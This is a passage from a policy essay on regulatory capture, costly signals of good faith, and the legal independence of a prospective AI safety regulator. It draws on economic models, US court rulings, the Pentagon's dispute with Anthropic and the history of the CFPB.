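The reward is whatever he gains by reporting the fact instead of hiding it, such as pay or promotion. In the original notation, k is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the company's extra cost of delivering one dollar's worth of favour.

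Suppose a government tester finds a flaw in a new AI model, and fixing it would cause a delay costing the developer $200 million. If k, the share of the developer's spending that reaches the tester, is 5 per cent, the developer has to spend $20 for every dollar the tester receives. The developer could still get up to $10 million to the tester before spending more than the delay would cost, and very few civil servants receive that much for reporting honestly.

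A legislature could raise the reward, which is part of what Laffont and Tirole recommend. This costs public money, and it may work less well in AI testing than in their model because a bonus for finding dangers could tempt a tester to exaggerate an ambiguous result. The condition also suggests three other levers.

The legislature can reduce the stake. If a failed test led to a limited release to vetted customers instead of a complete stop, the delay might cost the developer $40 million, and only $2 million would be at stake. In the model, the legislature does something similar by giving the company a contract under which it gains less from secrecy. The drawback is that the company also has less reason to cut its costs. With AI the drawback could be worse, because a limited release of a dangerous AI system may still be dangerous.

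It can also lower k by blocking the favour. If k falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the $10 million again becomes $2 million. But favours take many forms. Laffont and Tirole thought that cash bribes were uncommon and that hopes of a future job in the industry were more pervasive. A company can also befriend officials, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help elected politicians who have influence over it. Banning one kind of favour will push companies towards the others, and banning later jobs in the industry makes it harder to hire experts.

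The remaining option is to add a second independent observer. Suppose two testers have both found the flaw, and an honest report is worth $6 million to each. The developer can deliver only $10 million, which is enough to buy one tester's silence but not the $12 million needed for both. A companion paper, Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), gives a similar role to advocacy groups, which can use a public hearing to challenge a regulator who sides with the industry.

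The second observer must want the truth to come out, and an opponent of the company may not. In one version of the model, environmentalists want a factory to produce less, and they too can reward the agency for hiding information. The factory wants to hide low costs so that it can keep more money, while the environmentalists want to hide high costs because a badly informed legislature will order less production. Laffont and Tirole call the two groups "objective accomplices", and find that giving the environmentalists more power can increase the factory's profit. This result depends on the assumption that nobody can close the factory. Similarly, a campaign group that wants fewer AI models released might be an unreliable source when a model passes its tests.

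Adding observers also doesn't help if they lack skill. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their 2013 book on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter describe later work by Laffont and David Martimort, who argued that dividing an industry's supervision among several regulators makes collusion more expensive. But Moss and Carpenter also report a warning from the political scientist Nolan McCarty. Regulators of a very complex industry may not understand what they see, and splitting a small pool of experts between two agencies could make both more dependent on the industry. This warning probably applies to AI, because few people can test a frontier model well.

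Laffont and Tirole assumed that the legislature serves the public, which they admitted was an oversimplification. In Stigler's account, politicians themselves sell the regulation, and no reward scheme for testers would fix that.

### Capture without a bargain

An official can serve a company's interests without being rewarded for it if he sincerely shares its views, and he may share them because the company supplied most of what he knows. AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, and they can choose what to share and when. They can also suggest which risks count as serious and what a good test looks like, often before any official has thought about the question. A regulator may adopt a company's own safety test as the national standard for the good reason that nobody else has written one.

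Shared culture can also lead regulators to serve industry. Moss and Carpenter describe a chapter by the legal scholar James Kwak on officials who come to think that they serve the public best by doing what the industry wants. Kwak found that this sympathy arises because people trust those who seem to belong to their own group, those they know socially, and those they look up to. A young evaluator might have studied with the staff of an AI company, still have dinner with them, and think they are the cleverest people in the field. All three could affect the evaluator's judgment without any dishonesty. An agency that recruits mainly from AI safety campaigners could come to favor their movement in the same way.

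A ban on later employment in the industry doesn't change what a regulator already believes. A second observer still helps, but only if their teachers and friends differ from the first observer's. Kwak suggests bringing in outside academic advisers and appointing someone inside the agency to argue against the prevailing view.

Regulators can't and shouldn't avoid the industry altogether. Reiss (2012) objects that "capture" has become a "discussion ender", even though companies often help regulators foresee a rule's unintended effects. She thinks we should ask the empirical question of when a close relationship serves the public.

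### What would prove capture

Every regulation benefits somebody, so the fact that a group benefits is weak evidence that it influenced the regulator. Moss and Carpenter want evidence of how the group tried to influence the decision and whether its efforts changed the result. Their example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Historians had often attributed the refusal to the quiet influence of existing stations, which did not want competitors. Moss and a co-author went back to the records and found essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

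*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts a definition from Carpenter and others that makes the test for capture easier to apply. A policy counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes bad rules that industry did not influence and good rules that it successfully lobbied for.

Sacks charged that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture when it supported SB 53, California's transparency law. To meet this standard, he would have to show that the law harms the public, or at least serves it less well than some realistic alternative. That is not obvious, since the law's duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic. He might argue that the law discourages investors from backing start-ups that hope to grow that large. He would then need to show that Anthropic's support changed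 the law or helped it pass, perhaps by comparing drafts from before and after the company's meetings with legislators. Anthropic's public endorsement shows only that it tried to influence the outcome. Its influence may even have weakened the law, which would be a different kind of capture from the one Sacks alleged.

Moss and Carpenter call the weakening of rules "corrosive" capture, and think it is now probably much more common than the kind that keeps out competitors. They also separate strong capture from weak. If a rule has benefits B and costs K, and capture reduces its value by C, the capture is strong when

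B − K − C < η

where η is the least net benefit that would justify having the rule. Take η as zero, and imagine a testing rule with benefits of $900 million and costs of $400 million. If capture wastes $200 million, the rule is still worth $300 million, and the sensible response is to repair it. Only if capture wasted more than $500 million would the public be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

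For frontier AI, the benefit B is hard to estimate because most of it would come from preventing disasters, and people disagree enormously about how likely those disasters are. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see strong capture in almost any expensive rule, while someone who thinks it is grave could tolerate a good deal of favouritism.

### Early evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues asked experts how AI companies were influencing American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, along with one serving and one former congressional staffer. Four of the interviews were with experts in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts most often named these channels:

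| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies choose what to disclose or withhold | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to people they regard as important | 7 |
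| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that rules would be too weak or absent, the opposite of what Sacks and Andreessen fear. One interviewee described attempts to soften the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

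This is useful evidence about what informed outsiders noticed, but the counts don't measure how much each channel matters. The interviewers showed people a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers, and lobbying is easier to notice than deference. The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on which outcomes would count as capture. Since early 2024, several leading companies have asked for a regulator, so the fear of rules that favour incumbents deserves more attention than those interviews gave it.

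The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that AI safety rules are "particularly susceptible" to an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", meaning companies that profit from regulation and campaigners who support it on moral grounds. It accepts that many safety campaigners are sincere. But it says the public is already alarmed, legislators depend on companies to explain the technology, and fierce competition gives the leading companies a reason to want protection. It cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 per cent rated its benefits as high, and says the price of AI models of a given quality has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023.

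These are good reasons to expect attempts at capture, but the institute doesn't identify an AI rule that a company has captured. Its remedy, private governance, may not avoid the problem either. The institute cites credit-rating agencies as private bodies that competition keeps honest, but their record before the 2008 crisis hardly supports this. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also worries that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them, and would rely mainly on long-standing general law, such as the right to sue for harm. That avoids creating a new agency to capture, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, which is a serious drawback if the harm is a pandemic.

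### Other industries

Other groups besides AI companies might want to capture an AI regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and many other well-organised groups. If one agency controlled frontier AI, these groups could lobby it for rules that delayed AI or made it less useful, such as requiring a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball also says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, though the paper came out before the three leading AI companies began planning a standards authority together.

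Lawyers and doctors could use AI regulation to shield themselves from competition, as railways used limits on trucks in Stigler's account. This danger is underrated, partly because a doctor who asks for human review of medical advice sounds much more trustworthy than an AI company that asks for a licence, and the doctor may well be right. The danger should be smaller for an agency that deals only with catastrophic risks, since it could do little to protect a profession's fees.

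Ball thinks legislatures should settle these conflicts openly rather than leave them to a supposedly technical agency. That would make the bargaining easier to see, but it would not remove the pressure. The professions have plenty of allies in Congress, and legislatures passed many of the rules Stigler criticized.

### When the regulator is the threat

An agency that no company can influence may still abuse its power. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls this the inverse of capture. He proposes a system in which AI developers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government coordinator. He warns that officials could use it to spy on companies' technology under the guise of safety, to force developers to help the intelligence services or build secret access into their products, or to punish a company that had fallen out of political favour. Secret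 access would also expose the people who use those products. Mehta adds that a later government could make a voluntary reporting system compulsory and use it for purposes that companies never agreed to.

A developer facing the $200 million delay would gain that much from a tester's silence, but it would also give up roughly that much to avoid an unjustified delay. An official who can impose the delay at will might want something other than money or a job, such as for the company to drop a lawsuit against the government.

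Laffont and Tirole considered a related case, in which an agency demands payment from consumers by threatening to hide information that would help them. They concluded that the threat would normally be empty, because the agency would do better by telling the truth when the time came. The exception was an agency that could build a reputation for carrying out its threats even when doing so left it worse off. An AI regulator would deal repeatedly with the same few companies, so it would have the chance to build such a reputation.

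Reducing what a company stands to lose from a delay protects against both dangers, because the company then has less reason to buy an official's silence or give in to his threats. A second observer can also help, if he is free to say publicly that the model passed. But a ban on gifts and industry jobs does almost nothing to stop an official who wants obedience, and a regulator with no ties to the industry may find it easier to bully companies. Mehta suggests, among other protections, legal limits on how officials may use the reported data and a right to challenge the coordinator's decisions in court.

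## When a design choice is evidence of motive

The legal limits that Mehta proposes for his AI coordinator would protect companies from a bad official. The public might also learn something from them about the people who set up the office, because a founder who wanted to bully companies would have resisted such limits. Many safeguards don't provide this kind of evidence. For example, almost any founder will promise to consult widely, since he can break the promise without consequence.

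A safeguard is evidence of good faith only if someone seeking power would be less willing to accept it than someone seeking safety. This is separate from whether the safeguard is useful. Requiring an AI regulator to encrypt its files is a sensible precaution, but someone seeking power would accept it as readily as someone seeking safety, so it isn't evidence of good faith.

### Why some promises are believable

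A costly signal is an act that reveals motive because someone with the opposite motive would lose too much by doing it. The idea owes most to the economist Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers choose between applicants whose ability they cannot see.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it costs the less productive workers twice as much, in effort as well as money. The employer assumes that anyone with a certain amount of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Suppose that amount of education costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75. It raises a worker's pay by 1, so only the more productive workers get it, and the employer's assumption turns out to be right.

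If the education cost the two groups 0.8 and 0.4, everyone would get it, and if it cost them 2.4 and 1.2, nobody would. In either case, the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart. Between these extremes, a harder requirement raises the cost to the more productive workers without helping the employer identify them. The same is true of limits on an AI safety institution. An agency whose powers lapsed every month would deter a power-seeker, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted models tested. Once the limits are strict enough to separate power-seekers from people who want models tested, stricter ones weaken the agency and reveal nothing more about its founders.

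*The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) applies this reasoning to American presidents. A president may know that a threat is real but be unable to prove it, because the evidence is secret or too technical for most voters, and a dishonest president would make the same claim. Before invading Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush could have appointed a commission to examine the evidence for weapons of mass destruction and promised not to invade unless it found some. He would have kept his legal authority to invade, but breaking the promise would have hurt him politically. A president who wanted the war for some other reason would have hesitated to make that promise.

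An honest president might also hesitate to accept a limit on his power, since he would give up some control over a decision he thought urgent. Posner and Vermeule therefore regard accepting such a limit as better evidence of motive than refusing it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for leaders to make their threats and promises believable. A leader can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. He can also tie his hands by ensuring that he will suffer later if he breaks his word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

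Fearon's leaders were trying to show how much they wanted something, and spending a lot of money is good evidence of that. But someone who wants to control AI may want a new agency just as much as someone who wants to make AI safe, and may be willing to spend more to get it. Dustin Moskovitz's heavy spending on AI safety advocacy is strong evidence that he cares about the outcome, but a critic who suspects the movement of wanting influence can easily explain the spending as a way to get it.

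Tying an agency's hands is a better test because the cost depends on what the agency later does. Suppose a law made a regulator compensate any developer whose model it blocked for reasons outside its published criteria. A founder who meant to follow the criteria would expect the regulator to pay only for mistakes, while one who planned to punish critics would expect it to pay often. Posner and Vermeule consider a similar scheme for surveillance, in which people could sue if the government examined purely domestic calls. They doubt it would work well, partly because the treasury would pay the damages, so officials might not mind.

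Some expensive actions also make whoever takes them more powerful. Mobilising troops is expensive, but it makes a country more likely to win a war, and Slantchev (2005) showed in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that this makes bluffing possible. Similarly, an incumbent's spending on compliance can look like a sacrifice while the rule drives out its smaller competitors.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) makes the best-known historical argument that rulers can gain trust by giving up discretion. It argues that the institutions England created after the revolution of 1688 let the government commit itself credibly to respecting property rights, because the Crown could no longer change the rules whenever it liked. The evidence came from capital markets, where people became more willing to lend to the government.

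The English case also shows why accepting limits is imperfect evidence of modesty, since a government that can borrow more is stronger. *The paradox of power* (Mechanick 2026) argues that too few constraints can also weaken a modern president. A patient power-seeker might therefore accept real limits now to gain trust and, later, more authority. Posner and Vermeule concede that many dictators have been far-sighted.

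### How far to change one's mind

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance a safety-seeker accepts the feature ÷ chance a power-seeker accepts it)

Suppose an observer thinks the founders of an AI agency are as likely to want safety as power, so the odds of good faith are 1 to 1. The founders then accept a binding expiry date, after which the agency closes unless the legislature renews it. If 60 per cent of safety-seekers and 20 per cent of power-seekers would accept this, the ratio between them is 3. The odds of good faith become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either kind of founder accepts such features.

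Suppose the founders instead accept an advisory board whose advice the agency may ignore. If 90 per cent of safety-seekers and 85 per cent of power-seekers would agree to that, the ratio is only 1.06, and belief in their good faith rises to about 51 per cent. The table also shows the results if the founders refuse, and for an observer who started with only 5 per cent belief in their good faith.

| What the founders do | Ratio | Belief in good faith, from 50% | Belief in good faith, from 5% |
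|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the expiry date | 3.00 | 75% | 14% |
| Refuse the expiry date | 0.50 | 33% | 3% |
| Accept the advisory board | 1.06 | 51% | 5% |
| Refuse the advisory board | 0.67 | 40% | 3% |

The sceptic who starts at 5 per cent has odds of 1 to 19. The expiry date triples them to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. This is the same proportional change in odds as the first observer's, but the sceptic still thinks the agency is probably a power grab. Accepting the advisory board gains the founders very little trust, but refusing it would lower the first observer's trust by 10 percentage points. Founders should therefore usually accept safeguards that are easy to adopt, without expecting much credit.

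A second feature as strong as the expiry date would bring the first observer to 90 per cent and the sceptic to 32 per cent, but only if it were independent evidence. A power-seeker who accepts an expiry date because his friends in the legislature will renew the institution may accept annual budget votes for the same reason. Someone who already knew about the expiry date would then learn little about his motive from the budget votes.

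Signals can also become weaker evidence over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies show good intentions, examines how easily someone can fake a signal and how its meaning shifts once people have an incentive to send it. If critics treated expiry dates as proof of sincerity, power-seekers would learn to accept them. If their acceptance rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the same expiry date would raise the first observer's estimate only to 55 per cent. Routine renewal would have a similar effect, because power-seekers give up very little by accepting an expiry date that never closes anything.

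The ratio also depends on which power grab the observer fears. A politician who wants to control AI companies would dislike a rule that stops him from dismissing the regulator, but a leading AI company that wants to keep out competitors might welcome it. The rule is therefore good evidence against a power grab by the politician and almost none against one by the company.

### The fair-minded observer

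No design will satisfy everyone. Some people start with only 5 per cent confidence that the founders' motives are good, and some have a financial or political reason to keep making the accusation whatever the founders do. An institution therefore "cannot plausibly be read" as a power grab if a fair-minded observer with ordinary suspicion would not conclude that it was one, even if committed opponents still say it is.

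An observer with ordinary suspicion might start near even odds that the founders are seeking power. He assumes that they have interests, finds out what each safeguard would require them to give up, and trusts them less if an obvious safeguard is missing. English courts imagine a similar observer, one who is fair-minded and informed, and ask whether he would see a real possibility that a judge was biased.

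With the illustrative numbers, an expiry date alone does not meet the standard, because it leaves a 25 per cent chance of a power grab, which is still quite plausible. Two independent features, each as strong as the expiry date as evidence, leave a 10 per cent chance, and three leave about 4 per cent. The standard has no exact threshold, but it should be stricter for an agency that can block a model than for a panel that writes reports.

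Founders could abuse this standard by calling every critic a committed opponent. One way to check is to ask whether the critic can name a design he would accept. Gadinis, for example, would accept independent standards and audits, so he is open to persuasion. If someone like him still rejects a design, the founders should take this as a sign that it may have failed.

### Costly signals from AI companies

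Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper focused mainly on how governments and companies could reveal their intentions and avoid dangerous misunderstandings. It used Fearon's two kinds of signal and two more from the political scientist Kai Quek, which involve instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs fall due over time, like the cost of continuing to verify what an AI system does. Reducible costs come at the start, but signallers can recover them by keeping their word. CSET's examples include investing in interpretable AI models.

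Quek (2020) tested all four mechanisms experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. High-cost signals of every kind made a commitment more credible. Low-cost signals generally did no better than costless ones, except when the costs were reducible. These experiments were about international relations, so surveys would be needed to find out whether safeguards on a regulator persuade the public.

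CSET lists licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as an example of sunk costs. The example makes sense for a government that wants to show other governments it takes safety seriously, but supporting licensing is a poor signal from a leading AI company, because its critics accuse it of wanting licensing. CSET does warn that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments.

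Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product, a decision discussed in the brief's study of language models. This was a sacrifice, since a company seeking market power would normally want to be first. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that when Anthropic withheld a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it published a 244-page account of the model and gave selected technology partners access so that they could prepare their defences. Giving up general sales is evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic also chose the partners, which a suspicious observer could reasonably count as a gain in influence.

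Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause shows how weak a self-made promise can be. Under the policy that replaced it in February 2026, the company can release a model it has classified as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). A spokeswoman said that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Breaking the pledge put only Anthropic's reputation at risk, and the company decided to accept the damage. A contract or statute that an outsider could enforce would have been much harder to drop.

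### Successors, side effects and unread charters

Even perfect evidence of the founders' motives would not show what their institution will do. Sincere founders can still close a market to competitors, as the three labs did in the earlier hypothetical case, so a designer has to check compliance costs separately.

Founders also leave. Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem at the level of countries in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In most signalling models, a country's intentions stay the same, but real leaders change, and the same leaders may want more once they can have more. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. They also describe a "power shift" problem: a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may look trivial once AI has made it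 far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could behave well until then.

The people who accept an AI safety institution's limits may be gone in five years, and its power will grow as AI becomes more important. A fine of $50 million might deter an agency that supervises a few laboratories, but it would hardly matter to an official who could decide which company led the world economy.

Patell and Guest propose going beyond signals to "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action difficult or impossible. For example, a safety institution could never collect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that later officials could not steal or misuse them. An explicit disclaimer of authority is weaker unless a court will enforce it and the legislature would find it hard to repeal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways an institution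 can influence behaviour, by creating commitments and by serving as a costly signal. An AI agency needs the commitments more, because they can restrain officials whose motives nobody has yet had a chance to judge.

Very few people read charters, and Posner and Vermeule accept that their mechanisms are worth less when voters understand them less. They think the mechanisms help most when voters know enough to see what a president has given up but not enough to judge his policy directly. Most voters probably know too little about an AI agency's removal rules to be in that middle range.

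People who will never read the charter can still notice who supports the agency. In the late 1940s, President Truman was trying to persuade a war-weary public that the Soviet Union was dangerous. Arthur Vandenberg, a powerful Republican senator who had once opposed foreign commitments, backed him, and Posner and Vermeule think this must have made Truman's claims more credible. An endorsement from Sacks or Hemingway might do the same for an AI regulator. But such allies expect something in return. Truman had to consult Vandenberg and let the Republicans influence his foreign policy.

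## Independence from elected leaders

An ally like Vandenberg can change his mind, and the next president may have no obligation to him. Legislators can give an AI safety institution more lasting protection by writing its independence into the law that creates it, so that elected leaders cannot direct its everyday decisions. A company whose chatbot criticises the government would then have less to fear from the regulator. But voters would also find it harder to remove a regulator who did the job badly, and opponents could fairly ask who had put him in charge.

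### What makes an institution independent

An institution's formal independence depends mainly on who appoints its officials, how long they serve, who may dismiss them and why, who controls its budget, and who reviews its decisions. Each of these factors is relevant to a different version of the charge that the institution is a power grab.

| Part | Usual protection | Accusation it answers | Weak point |
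|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The legislature must approve the government's choice | A party or movement will fill the agency with its own people | One party may control both |
| Term | Fixed terms that end in different years | The next government will take over the agency at once | Officials can resign early |
| Dismissal | Removal protection, which allows dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty | A politician will use the agency against his critics | It also protects an official who favours the industry |
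| Budget | Money from a levy or other fixed source, without a yearly vote | Companies will persuade legislators to starve the agency | Legislators lose a way to discipline it |
| Review | Appeals to a court | Officials will block a model to punish its maker or help a rival | Judges often defer to officials on security |

Long terms do little to make commissioners independent unless they are also protected from removal. Suppose an AI commission has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A new president who had to wait for terms to expire would not have appointed a majority until his third year. If he could dismiss members at will, he could remove all five in his first week.

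None of these protections lowers the cost of complying, so they don't answer the charge that safety rules shut out smaller rivals.

### The Supreme Court's two rulings

Congress lost much of its control over dismissals on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer protection regulator, whenever he likes. Trump had removed two commissioners in March 2025. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, he said only that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

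The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes the Supreme Court's reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president, so officials who use it act on his behalf and must answer to him, which means he must be able to dismiss them. In 1935 the Court had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal because it saw their work as partly legislative and partly judicial. The Court overruled that decision because, in Roberts's view, the commission does executive work when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

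The majority's argument is partly about democracy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* quotes its description of a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials up to the president and from him to the people. Voters can replace a president but have no direct way to replace a commissioner. On this view, an independent AI regulator would be a kind of power grab, however well intended.

On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had accused her of making false statements on mortgage applications. Roberts wrote that a cause for removal must show unfitness for the post, so wanting someone more congenial is not enough. Cook should also have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The ruling did not settle whether Trump could eventually remove her.

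Roberts justified treating the central bank differently by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated outside presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of money. This exception depends on a tradition about two centuries old, which AI regulation lacks, even though a president might be as tempted to interfere with an AI licence as with interest rates. Congress can't solve this by having the Federal Reserve regulate AI, because the Court also said that the Fed may not have new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

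Congress probably cannot limit the president's power to fire the heads of a new agency that licenses AI models, writes binding rules or sues developers. It can still require the Senate to approve the president's nominees. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also set a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) or require more than a simple majority for a decision.

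Suppose an AI commission has five seats, with two for the party out of power, and needs four votes to block a model. A president who wanted to punish a hostile developer would need at least one opposition vote. If he dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three could not block anything. The four-vote rule therefore protects developers from a vindictive president, at least until the Senate approves more obedient replacements, but it leaves the public exposed to a negligent president, who could disable the commission with the same two dismissals.

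A body that only tests models and publishes results might be able to keep its leaders' protection from removal, because the Court declined to define the full extent of executive power. Congress could also put the testers in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for 15 years and cannot be dismissed by the president. A body in that branch can investigate but cannot enforce the law. Gadinis and others would turn to private standard-setters instead.

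Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control the agencies. Legislators drafting AI bills today know this, so they should assume that any power they give a new agency will belong to the president, including a future president they dislike.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers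 who might endanger national security. He also said he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws with different routes for judicial review (Mayer Brown, 2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as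 essential a few days before calling it a danger, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic and had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority read a 2018 procurement law as covering anyone who could manipulate a product to deny its use. It wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Lin had found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military was running it, but the appeals judges answered that the company still shapes each new version through training.

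The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law she applied, which defines risk more narrowly than the one before the appeals court. On free speech, the judges considered much the same dispute but disagreed about why Anthropic was excluded. Lin attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court pointed to the company's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

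In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

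The government's supporters had the opposite fear. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company should not keep a "private veto" over lawful military operations. He wrote that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war, not profit-seeking companies. This is a serious point, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A government that dislikes their terms should be free to buy from someone else, as Lin accepted, but that is very different from ordering thousands of other companies to avoid Anthropic.

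The Pentagon was acting as a customer, not an AI regulator, so the case is only partial evidence of how a president would use a safety agency. But it does show how much the right to go to court depends on the wording of the law. Two judges could believe that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and still uphold the designation, because the definition of risk was so broad. A law that let an AI agency block any model that "poses a risk to national security" would leave a developer little to argue on appeal. If the law instead listed particular capabilities and required test results, a court could check the agency's decision against them.

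### A regulator designed to resist capture

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after a financial crisis in which existing regulators had done little about abusive mortgages. Its designers expected lenders to fight it, so they gave it a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for cause, and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve up to a cap. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) notes that Congress deliberately kept this funding outside the annual budget process. Lobbyists therefore could not stall the bureau by deadlocking a commission, or shrink it through allies on a budget committee.

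Critics called the bureau unaccountable, with some justification. A new president might have to spend most of a term with a director the previous president had chosen, and Congress could not cut the budget without passing a new law. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Constitution did not allow removal protection for a single director with so much power. It struck out the protection and left the rest of the bureau intact. Trade groups for payday lenders then challenged the bureau's funding, but the Court rejected their argument 7–2 in 2024. The majority held that Congress need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it.

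These lawsuits are modest evidence that the design worked, since companies seldom sue a regulator they control. But the Court struck down only the removal protection, which left one official in charge of the whole bureau and let the president replace that official at will.

In February 2025 Trump gave the job, on an acting basis, to his budget director, Russell Vought. The administration tried to dismiss up to 90 per cent of the staff, and later about two-thirds, but the courts stopped it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026), Trump and his officials called the bureau a politicised burden on business, while Democrats called the cuts a giveaway to industry. In his *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought* (2026), Vought told the Senate that he had found an agency that was "weaponized, out-of-control".

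The protected funding also had a weakness, because the bureau receives money only when its director asks for it. In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve, which was running at a loss, had no earnings for the bureau to draw on. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules* (2026) reports that a judge rejected this argument in March 2026 and called it a "transparent attempt" to close the bureau. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026) reports that he also warned that the government's theory would cut off funds during an economic upheaval, when consumers most need protection. Congress had by then reduced the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 per cent of a measure of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

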